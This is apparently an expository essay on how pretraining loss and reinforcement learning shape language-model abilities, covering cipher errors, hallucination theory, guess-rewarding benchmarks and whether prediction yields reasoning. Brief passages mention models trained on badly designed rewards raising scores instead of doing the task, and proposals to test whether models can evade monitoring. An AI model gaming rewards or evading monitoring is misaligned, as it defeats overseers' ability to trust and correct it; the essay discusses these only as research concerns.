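A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit, and it provides that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the verdict is usually predictable and provides about 0.08 bits on average.

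As Ord emphasizes, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn far less in either case. Scores for partial success can provide more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use, while the success of an attempt almost always matters for the task. In the multiplication example, 100 verdicts were enough to double how often the model used the better method because it could already use both methods and only had to learn which to prefer. Reinforcement learning would be a very slow way to teach it a new fact, such as where Elvis Presley was born.

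Ord suspects that reinforcement learning leads to a loss of breadth. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, including many that no developer had in mind, while reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills developers choose to train. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

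*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organization Epoch AI, provides some evidence for this view. An index based on WeirdML V2 kept rising at the same rate while other measures of ability accelerated. WeirdML gives a model five chances to submit working code and no external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But this is only one index, and Epoch AI offers the lack of such training as one possible explanation.

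### New abilities, or old ones made likelier

The multiplication example also raises the question of whether reinforcement learning ever creates an ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the methods then in use did not. It found that models trained with verifiable rewards showed no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning and that their abilities remained within those of their base models.

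They compared the models' coverage. The trained models often did better with one attempt per problem. With many attempts, though, they covered no more problems than their base models, and sometimes fewer. A made-up case with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
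| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once. But it has shifted probability toward methods that work on problem A, so the model now almost never tries the method that solves problem B.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) explains why standard training has trouble going further. Standard training learns from the model's own attempts, so a problem with no correct attempts gives it nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training samples 16 attempts, all 16 will fail 99.8 percent of the time. When they all fail, every reward is zero, and so is the policy gradient. Training therefore gets the least feedback from the problems that most require new reasoning.

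The paper's answer, as its title indicates, is a curriculum, which orders training tasks so that success on easier ones makes success on harder ones more likely. Suppose a problem requires three skills, and the model succeeds at each once in 100 attempts. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, far too rarely for the training to work. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each skill to 90 percent, it will solve the whole problem about 73 percent of the time. The transformers that learned to trace long paths after training on a mixture of short and long puzzles benefited from a similar effect. In the 2025 paper *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues also disagreed with Yue's conclusion, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve.

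Part of the disagreement is about what counts as already having an ability. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a base model can in principle write any text, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. With unlimited attempts it would solve every problem, and training could not add to that. The claim that a trained model's abilities stay within those of its base model is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

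Whether training adds a new ability can also depend on whether we look at single steps or whole attempts. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 steps, and a base model gets each right with an independent probability of 90 percent. It completes all of them about once in 10^46 attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the rate to 99.9 percent per step, the model succeeds 37 percent of the time. By the coverage test this is a new ability, although the base model could already do every step fairly reliably. Saying that training is "only making existing abilities likelier" can therefore be accurate about the steps but misleading about the result.

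Coverage can also fall without the model losing the ability. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training examples that show which choice someone made but not why. Consider the problem "a = 3, b = a + 2, c = a + 5, d = b + 1, e = c + 4. What is e?" A solution that works forward from a has to compute either b or c next. Only c leads to e, but the solution doesn't show how its writer knew that. A solution that works backward from e involves no such choice, because e depends only on c, and c only on a.

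Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models, with about half a billion and one billion parameters, to imitate solutions to longer problems of this kind. With backward solutions, the models quickly became and stayed almost perfect at any number of attempts. With forward solutions, success on a single attempt kept improving, but coverage with many attempts rose at first and then fell. The models had become very confident at the forks, whether they chose the right branch or the wrong one. Adding a short reason for each choice to the forward solutions prevented the fall. The researchers report the same contrast under reinforcement learning, so the training method is not the only cause.

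A similar effect appeared in school-level word problems. Half of the training solutions were in ordinary language and half were Python programs. Coverage fell only slightly when the models were trained on both kinds of solution for each problem. With only one kind per problem, coverage with many attempts eventually dropped sharply, although the overall mixture was the same.

Nguyen and colleagues recovered much of the lost coverage without further training. They started attempts with different tokens, drawn evenly from the eight most probable, and let the model continue normally. With repeated sampling, this solved considerably more problems. In some models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, starting with "Okay" led to longer solutions with more checking. On arithmetic in unfamiliar number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, openings of this kind raised performance by up to 60 percent.

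Most of this work trained small models to imitate written solutions, so it doesn't show how much coverage today's largest models lose. But it does weaken the inference from Yue's results that a trained model has lost methods its base model had. A trained model that solves fewer problems in 100 attempts than its base model may still have those methods but rarely start using them.

### The abilities OpenAI ties to lower loss

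If later training mostly brings out abilities that a base model already has, the loss in pretraining should be a good guide to how capable a model can become. Jakub Pachocki takes roughly this view in a November 2026 post for OpenAI. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor whose latent abilities prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out. The post gives the *log-perplexity*, another name for the cross-entropy loss, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5:

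| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | The model OpenAI used on open mathematics problems | Groundbreaking results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached | Further major abilities, not yet known |

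OpenAI measured these values on its own internal code. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was on average equal to that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the uncertainty of the model at 0.76 was equal to that of a choice among 2.1. Small differences per token multiply over a text, so falling from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical stretch of 100 tokens about three million times as probable.

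The improvement has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. Ord's 2025 remark that pretraining had made very little progress since GPT-4 is therefore out of date. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI's own contributions.

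The table matches losses with abilities after the fact. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and doesn't know what will appear at a loss of 0.68. Mowshowitz asks how much of the match is causal, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. A lower loss must come from better predictions, but the loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, so it doesn't show which predictions improved.

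Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in loss as a common measure of progress. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. The loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, most notably chains of thought, which greatly increase a model's abilities without lowering its loss. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because nobody knows the entropy of the test text.

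Without knowing the minimum loss, we can't easily say how large an improvement is. If the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same change would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger gains in intelligence, but we can't tell how close the models are to it.

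### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki proposed that AI companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on development. They would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he considers it a poor basis for a limit, partly because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

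Kaplan supports this by comparing models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
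| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in ability. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write long chains of thought before answering, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. We should expect the losses to be nearly equal, since they describe the base model, before this training begins. Measuring loss afterward wouldn't reliably show the gain either. Reinforcement learning moves probabilities away from the frequencies in ordinary text, so a model could become more capable while its loss on that text got worse.

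GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other OpenAI models in the table but scored 12 points below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Loss still matters, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o and OpenAI trained neither model to reason at length. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

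The same pattern appears on a larger scale over several years. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

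Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement. Epoch AI points out that, at about the same time, companies also began letting models use much more computation per answer and write out reasoning tokens. These changes depend on each other, because a model gains little from a longer chain of thought unless it has learned to use one. The scores in Kaplan's table measure their combined effect.

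Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to change what companies do. According to IT之家, Kaplan cites *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Companies could stay under the limit by using weaker base models and more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach models to raise their scores instead of doing the task well. Kaplan would instead test finished models, test directly whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

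Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't measure advances made after pretraining, so the two disagree mainly about how much a limit should depend on loss. Their evidence is compatible. OpenAI's mathematics results came after a large fall in loss, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no fall, so pretraining and the training after it can both produce large gains.

### Why the two companies' losses are not comparable

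Anthropic published its own loss curve with Kaplan's reply, covering models from Claude 1 to its latest internal ones. According to Faisal, Kaplan warns that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared, not how well the two companies' models predict, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

The choice of text alone can produce large differences in loss. Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token on Reddit stories, while GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's code. Code follows stricter rules than stories do, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is the better predictor.

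Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a text of 1,000 characters, with a total loss of 200 nats. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is as large as the one between OpenAI's recent models and GPT-3.5, although the two models predict the text equally well.

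Changes of this kind may even affect comparisons among OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a switch to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, a model of unchanged quality would have about 5 percent higher loss per token, and the graph would understate any real improvement. Ord raises the broader possibility that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

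Microsoft showed how to compare models fairly by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission. The model divides text into tokens the same way as OpenAI's models, so its result of 0.819 is directly comparable. Microsoft says this is close to the result of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies whose models use different tokens report bits per byte instead. They would still need a shared test text that stays out of everyone's training data.

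## Errors that trace back to the prediction objective

A language model with a low loss predicts ordinary text well, but it makes characteristic errors when the right answer is a sentence that hardly anyone would write or a fact that hardly anyone has written down. Researchers have traced several of these errors to pretraining.

### A pull toward likely text

People in online forums hide puzzle hints with *rot-13*, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding is mechanical and works the same way whatever the message says, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, found that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the decoded sentence was. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building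 a bridge of their own?" and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given the coded message, is proportional to

P(coded message | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second measures how likely the answer is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so the second factor does not matter. A network estimates the fit imperfectly, so several candidates remain, and those that are more likely as ordinary text have an advantage.

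In one test sentence, the coded word "punagrq" stood for "chanted". The code for "changed", "punatrq", differs by one letter. Suppose a model's reading of the letters favors "chanted" by 20 to 1, but the rest of the sentence, "their names were … for security reasons", favors "changed" by 100 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 1 for the wrong word. GPT-4 did write "changed" here. On a set of similar sentences, it and GPT-3.5 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. Decoding always took the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the errors.

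Models also do worse on rare tasks. Rot-13 is more than 100 times as common in web text as rot-12, which is no harder. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3 percent with any other shift. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely answers and rare tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do such tasks. They mostly used simple prompts that didn't ask for written steps.

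Training a model to reason at length reduced the effect. The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested a preview version of o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 percent for the most likely answers to 47 percent for the least likely. Rare tasks caused much less trouble than before. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 percent of the time, against 100 percent for first letters, though second letters took far more reasoning tokens. The gap in accuracy reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse.

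*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the tendency to produce likely words even when the correct text is meaningless. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh", which was encoded using a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". The model described the method correctly but wrote "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first string with an English word.

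Later tests also found that models can improve on rare ciphers. Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, is rarer in training text than the shift cipher. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini decoded Atbash much better than GPT-4o did. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), instructions that spelled out a strategy helped most with uncommon shifts. But these tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how strongly the best models of late 2026 are pulled toward what is common in training text. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run code. A few lines of Python decode odd messages as well as ordinary ones.

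### When the training text gives away the answer

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced path puzzles like the ones Xu and colleagues used, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. Take the same list of connections as before:

14–2, 5–12, 7–3, 9–14, 12–7, 5–9.

Xu and colleagues' models had to name only the first point after the center. Bachmann and Nagarajan's had to write the whole path from the center, 5, to the destination, 2, which is 5, 9, 14, 2. Under teacher forcing, the network sees the correct path up to each point it has to predict:

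| Path shown so far | Next point | Easy way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | None, since both 5–9 and 5–12 begin with 5 |
| 5, 9 | 14 | Find the connection that begins with 9 |
| 5, 9, 14 | 2 | Find the connection that begins with 14 |

Only the first prediction requires looking ahead to the destination. The others are trivial, because the correct path is already clear from the preceding text. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but stopped when its trainer gave involuntary cues.

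The shortcut also makes the first point harder to learn. Once the network predicts the later points almost perfectly, their gradients are close to zero and no longer push it toward working backward from the destination. The only remaining feedback comes from the first point and, as in Xu and colleagues' tests, does not reward partial progress. If a solution takes four operations and the network could use any of ten at each stage, only one of the 10,000 combinations does better than chance.

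A model that has learned only the shortcut can score well on ordinary measures. In the example, it predicts the first point correctly half the time and the other two every time, so it gets 83 percent of the tokens right and has a low average loss of 0.23 nats. But it solves only half of the puzzles, and with ten paths it would solve a tenth.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models (a small transformer, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has no attention) on up to 200,000 puzzles, until the models answered all of them correctly. On new puzzles of the same size and shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random. To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a random first point, which might lie on the wrong path. The models nearly always followed that path to its end, except on some puzzles with many paths.

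This differs from the compounding errors LeCun describes, because the model fails at the first step rather than making a mistake somewhere along the way. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking program could extract a plan from such a model. A program could still solve these puzzles by repeated sampling, because a path with the wrong first point ends in the wrong place, which the program can detect.

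Two changes to the training helped. When the models had to write the path backward, as 2, 14, 9, 5, each point followed from the one before, and even models without pretraining learned the task. The second change replaced the revealed path with identical placeholder tokens, so the network had to predict every point from the puzzle alone. On some of the easier puzzles, GPT-2 Large learned the later points first and then solved new puzzles. In most cases, though, this training was too hard for the models to fit even their training examples.

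Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects stories. A novel may open with a conflict and reveal the backstory later, although its author had to invent the backstory first. They conjecture that a model trained on such novels would learn to write arbitrary conflicts with contrived resolutions, but they haven't tested this. Next-token training doesn't always prevent a model from preparing ahead, since Haiku chooses a rhyme before starting the line. Xu and colleagues' larger models also learned to find the first point when the path was short enough.

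### Good forecasts that produce false statements

McCoy and colleagues also asked models for the birthdays of public figures, and all five models did much worse on less common names. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the date has to have been in the model's training data. When it wasn't, the model often gives a date anyway. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

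In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

Suppose a model has learned that a date follows "Her birthday is" but has no information about this person's birthday. Under the logarithmic rule, its best forecast gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.27 percent. The program then draws one date and adds it to the text. That date is a guess and will be wrong 364 times in 365, but it reads as a statement of fact because the sampled token doesn't show the uncertainty in the prediction.

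Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by turning a language model into a classifier that labels statements true or false. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes is entirely true, and half are chosen at random from E plausible falsehoods. The classifier labels a statement true if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E.

Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so accepting one adds 1/(2E) to the judge's error rate. The model writes any falsehood the judge accepts with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share.

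The judge can also reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 10 percent of the training text, and therefore 5 percent of the test. If the model is *calibrated*, it gives statements below the cutoff the same total probability as the training text does, here 10 percent. True statements can account for very little of that, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of the 10 percent therefore goes to falsehoods, which is again about twice the judge's error rate. In symbols,

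model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of true statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If nothing in the training text helps to tell true birthdays from false ones, the judge is wrong about half the time, and the model is wrong almost always.

For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how many appear only once in the training text. If 200 of 1,000 birthdays appear only once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about 20 percent of further mentions would be of people the text hasn't covered. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model should then get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

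Some false statements have other causes. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like this to models processing text as tokens instead of individual letters. Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Publications usually appear in several places, so the theory's lower bound on errors about them should be small, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. The researchers suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database.

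Another objection concerns what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that can occur in the source of the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The later proof avoids this by allowing any division of statements into true and false, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make models err more.

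None of this makes hallucinations inevitable in a finished chatbot. The proof applies to calibrated models, and later training can teach a model to decline to answer, as OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* emphasizes. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text badly.

### Tests that reward a guess

Later training has reduced hallucinations without eliminating them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests the paper reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and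 it gave very little.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect of the scoring rule. The last row is calculated from the others:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

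Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. Guessing therefore raises the average score only if p is above L/(1 + L), which is 50 percent for a penalty of one point and 75 percent for three. When they told the same two models that there was no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer and overtook o4-mini, getting 21.8 percent right compared with o4-mini's 20.2 percent.

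They then tried a simple remedy on four stronger models in February 2026. Each model answered a question twice and checked whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined to answer:

| | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy with the check | Average score, stated penalty of 1 | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
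| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty without the check wasn't enough, because with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows what the usual scoring would encourage, but not that developers have rejected remedies because of that scoring, or that models trained under the new rules would hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary tests resemble real use in one respect, since people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be.

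Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. A student who knows nothing about the cotton gin could still invent an essay about it, including a made-up historian, for a one-in-a-million chance of full marks, but most students would be too embarrassed. Alexander argues that a model has no such shame, because its training rewarded right guesses and didn't punish wrong ones. On this view, models make things up by default, and when they stop, it is because companies trained them to after pretraining.

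Alexander's account of the incentive fits right-or-wrong tests and reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, but it doesn't fit pretraining, where the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes overconfidence. In Alexander's example, "I went out with my friend Mr.", the best single guess is "Smith", but pretraining teaches the model to give "Smith" a probability that matches how often it actually comes next. Alexander's main point still holds, because an invented name can still be the best answer the model has.

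### Training that looks further ahead

Several methods change the training objective so that a network must account for more than the next token. In *multi-token prediction*, the network also predicts tokens further ahead at each position. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained to predict one extra token.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how the prediction objective affects a network's activations. They trained small transformers to find routes through artificial maps, then compared activations at positions where the next step differed but the one after it was the same. With ordinary next-token training, these activations were only 0.03 more similar than those at random pairs of positions, on a scale where 1 means identical. Training to predict two tokens ahead raised the difference to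 0.21, so the network had begun to represent where routes were heading.

The same training can teach false connections. If the only routes in the data are A–C–E and B–D–E, a network trained to predict E two steps after A can get there equally well through C or D. In a minimal model, training therefore strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Zhong, Liao and colleagues reduced such errors by also training the network to predict its own later activations. They report more valid routes as a result, including on data from Manhattan taxi rides.

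*Latent lookahead* uses extra computation before the model chooses a token. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) have the network feed its activations back into itself for a set number of steps without sampling any tokens. They train each hidden step to predict one of the upcoming tokens, and earlier steps can use information from later ones. In a Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3. If a later cell in the same row must be 3, the network can use this to choose 1 before writing anything.

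They tested the method on two-layer transformers trained from scratch. One comparison model received the same number of extra tokens before its answer, but without training to predict the future from them:

| Task | Ordinary training | Extra tokens only | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which of two points a network of links leads to | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
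| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

More computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers reached only 80 percent on the small Sudokus, while a lookahead model with roughly the same amount of computation reached 89 percent. The three-point gain on mazes is too small to mean much, since it amounts to six mazes in a test set of about 200. More importantly, the method didn't carry over to pretrained language models. When Noci and colleagues added it to two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, results on mathematics and logic were mixed and about the same overall as with ordinary training.

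*Diffusion language models* do not generate text in left-to-right order. They start with a text in which every position is blank or scrambled and fill it in over several rounds, using context from both sides. On the path puzzle, such a model could write 14 before 9. Noci and colleagues cite studies in which these models made large gains on Sudoku, where the easiest cell to fill is often not the first.

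### How much the order of writing explains

The path puzzle is the best evidence that order matters, but it doesn't show that writing one token at a time is the problem. The models that learned to write the path backward still wrote one token at a time and trained with teacher forcing. Latent lookahead models also write one token at a time, and they did worse when Noci and colleagues had them write several tokens at once from the same hidden steps. The difficulty comes when a text states a decision before the information that justifies it. A model can often avoid this by writing out its working first, as Xu and colleagues' models did when they traced paths of 20 steps.

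Generating text in a different order would do little to reduce the bias toward likely text. McCoy and colleagues expect this bias in any system that models the probability of text, and they expect difficulty with rare tasks in any system that learns from statistics. A diffusion model trained on the same documents would also assign a higher probability to "changed" than to "chanted".

Generating text one word at a time doesn't explain invented birthdays. Kalai and colleagues (2025) state that their analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction, and note that human speakers also produce one word at a time. A diffusion model that has never seen a person's birthday can fill in the date after the rest of the text, but it will still have 365 dates to choose from.

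## Whether a system trained to predict can reason

Invented birthdays and misread ciphers show that training on prediction affects how a finished model behaves. Many critics go further and argue that because a model was trained to predict text, it does nothing else, and so can't reason. Whether this follows depends partly on what "reasoning" means, and people on both sides use the word in at least three ways.

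### Three meanings of "reasoning"

Consider the puzzle "Ana is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Cleo. Who is the tallest?"

| Meaning of "reasoning" | What it requires here | How we could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching right answers on new problems | Answering "Ana", and doing as well with other names and orders | Test the system on unfamiliar puzzles |
| Following valid steps internally | Linking the two comparisons | Examine and alter its activations |
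| Grasping what the words refer to | Knowing what people and heights are | Disputed |

A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A program that always picks the first name gets this puzzle right without linking the two sentences, and gives the wrong answer when their order changes. The proof checker Lean accepts only valid steps but has no access to anything outside its symbols. A person who knows what height is can still give the wrong answer, "Ben".

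Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that reasoning isn't a very well-defined concept. He tentatively defined it as thinking about something a little more and getting a better answer (Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). A chain of thought that raises accuracy would meet this definition, whatever happens inside the network.

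By the first meaning, the question is largely settled. GPT-6 Astra answered a question Erdős posed in 1931 that nobody had solved, so the answer was not in its training text. Kelsey Piper gives a more everyday example in The Argument. When a video game that Claude was modifying for Piper crashed, Claude found the screenshot of the error message, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, and the game then ran. One reader replied that Claude's work on a larger programming project had contained subtle bugs and saved no time overall. Both stories are about how good the work was, so they bear only on the first meaning.

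Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a February 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argue that today's systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* replies that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, and that an ever better approximation of intelligence isn't the same as intelligence. This objection would stand even if all the scores were correct, because it concerns whether they show general intelligence.

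### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument that prediction can't produce understanding relies on the third meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, the purposes for which people use them. The relation consists of pairs (e, i), where e might be "Open the window!" and i is what the speaker wants to happen. Understanding means working out i from e. A system trained only to predict text receives many examples of e but none of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation, however much text it is trained on.

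In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, because those messages only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to write in response to similar messages. A finds the reply meaningful only because A assumes that somebody meant it. Then a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "stick" or "bear" refers to. GPT-2 produced "You're not going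 to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it much the same question.

The argument combines a claim about meaning with a forecast that the octopus's messages will eventually go wrong. The forecast has held up badly. According to a comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post that criticizes arguments of this kind, Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Malach's network, trained only on text, later did much harder arithmetic.

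Bender and Koller argued that more text wouldn't help, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But a network doesn't need to have memorized a reply that it can compute. Haiku's method of adding 36 and 59 is a small example.

Something similar applies to their example of a model that reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program. They concede that the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, but say a developer would have to equip the model to recognize and interpret them. Next-token training seems to make this unnecessary. If a test contains `add(36, 59) == 95`, the loss on "95" falls when the network computes the sum, even if no developer has equipped it to recognize tests.

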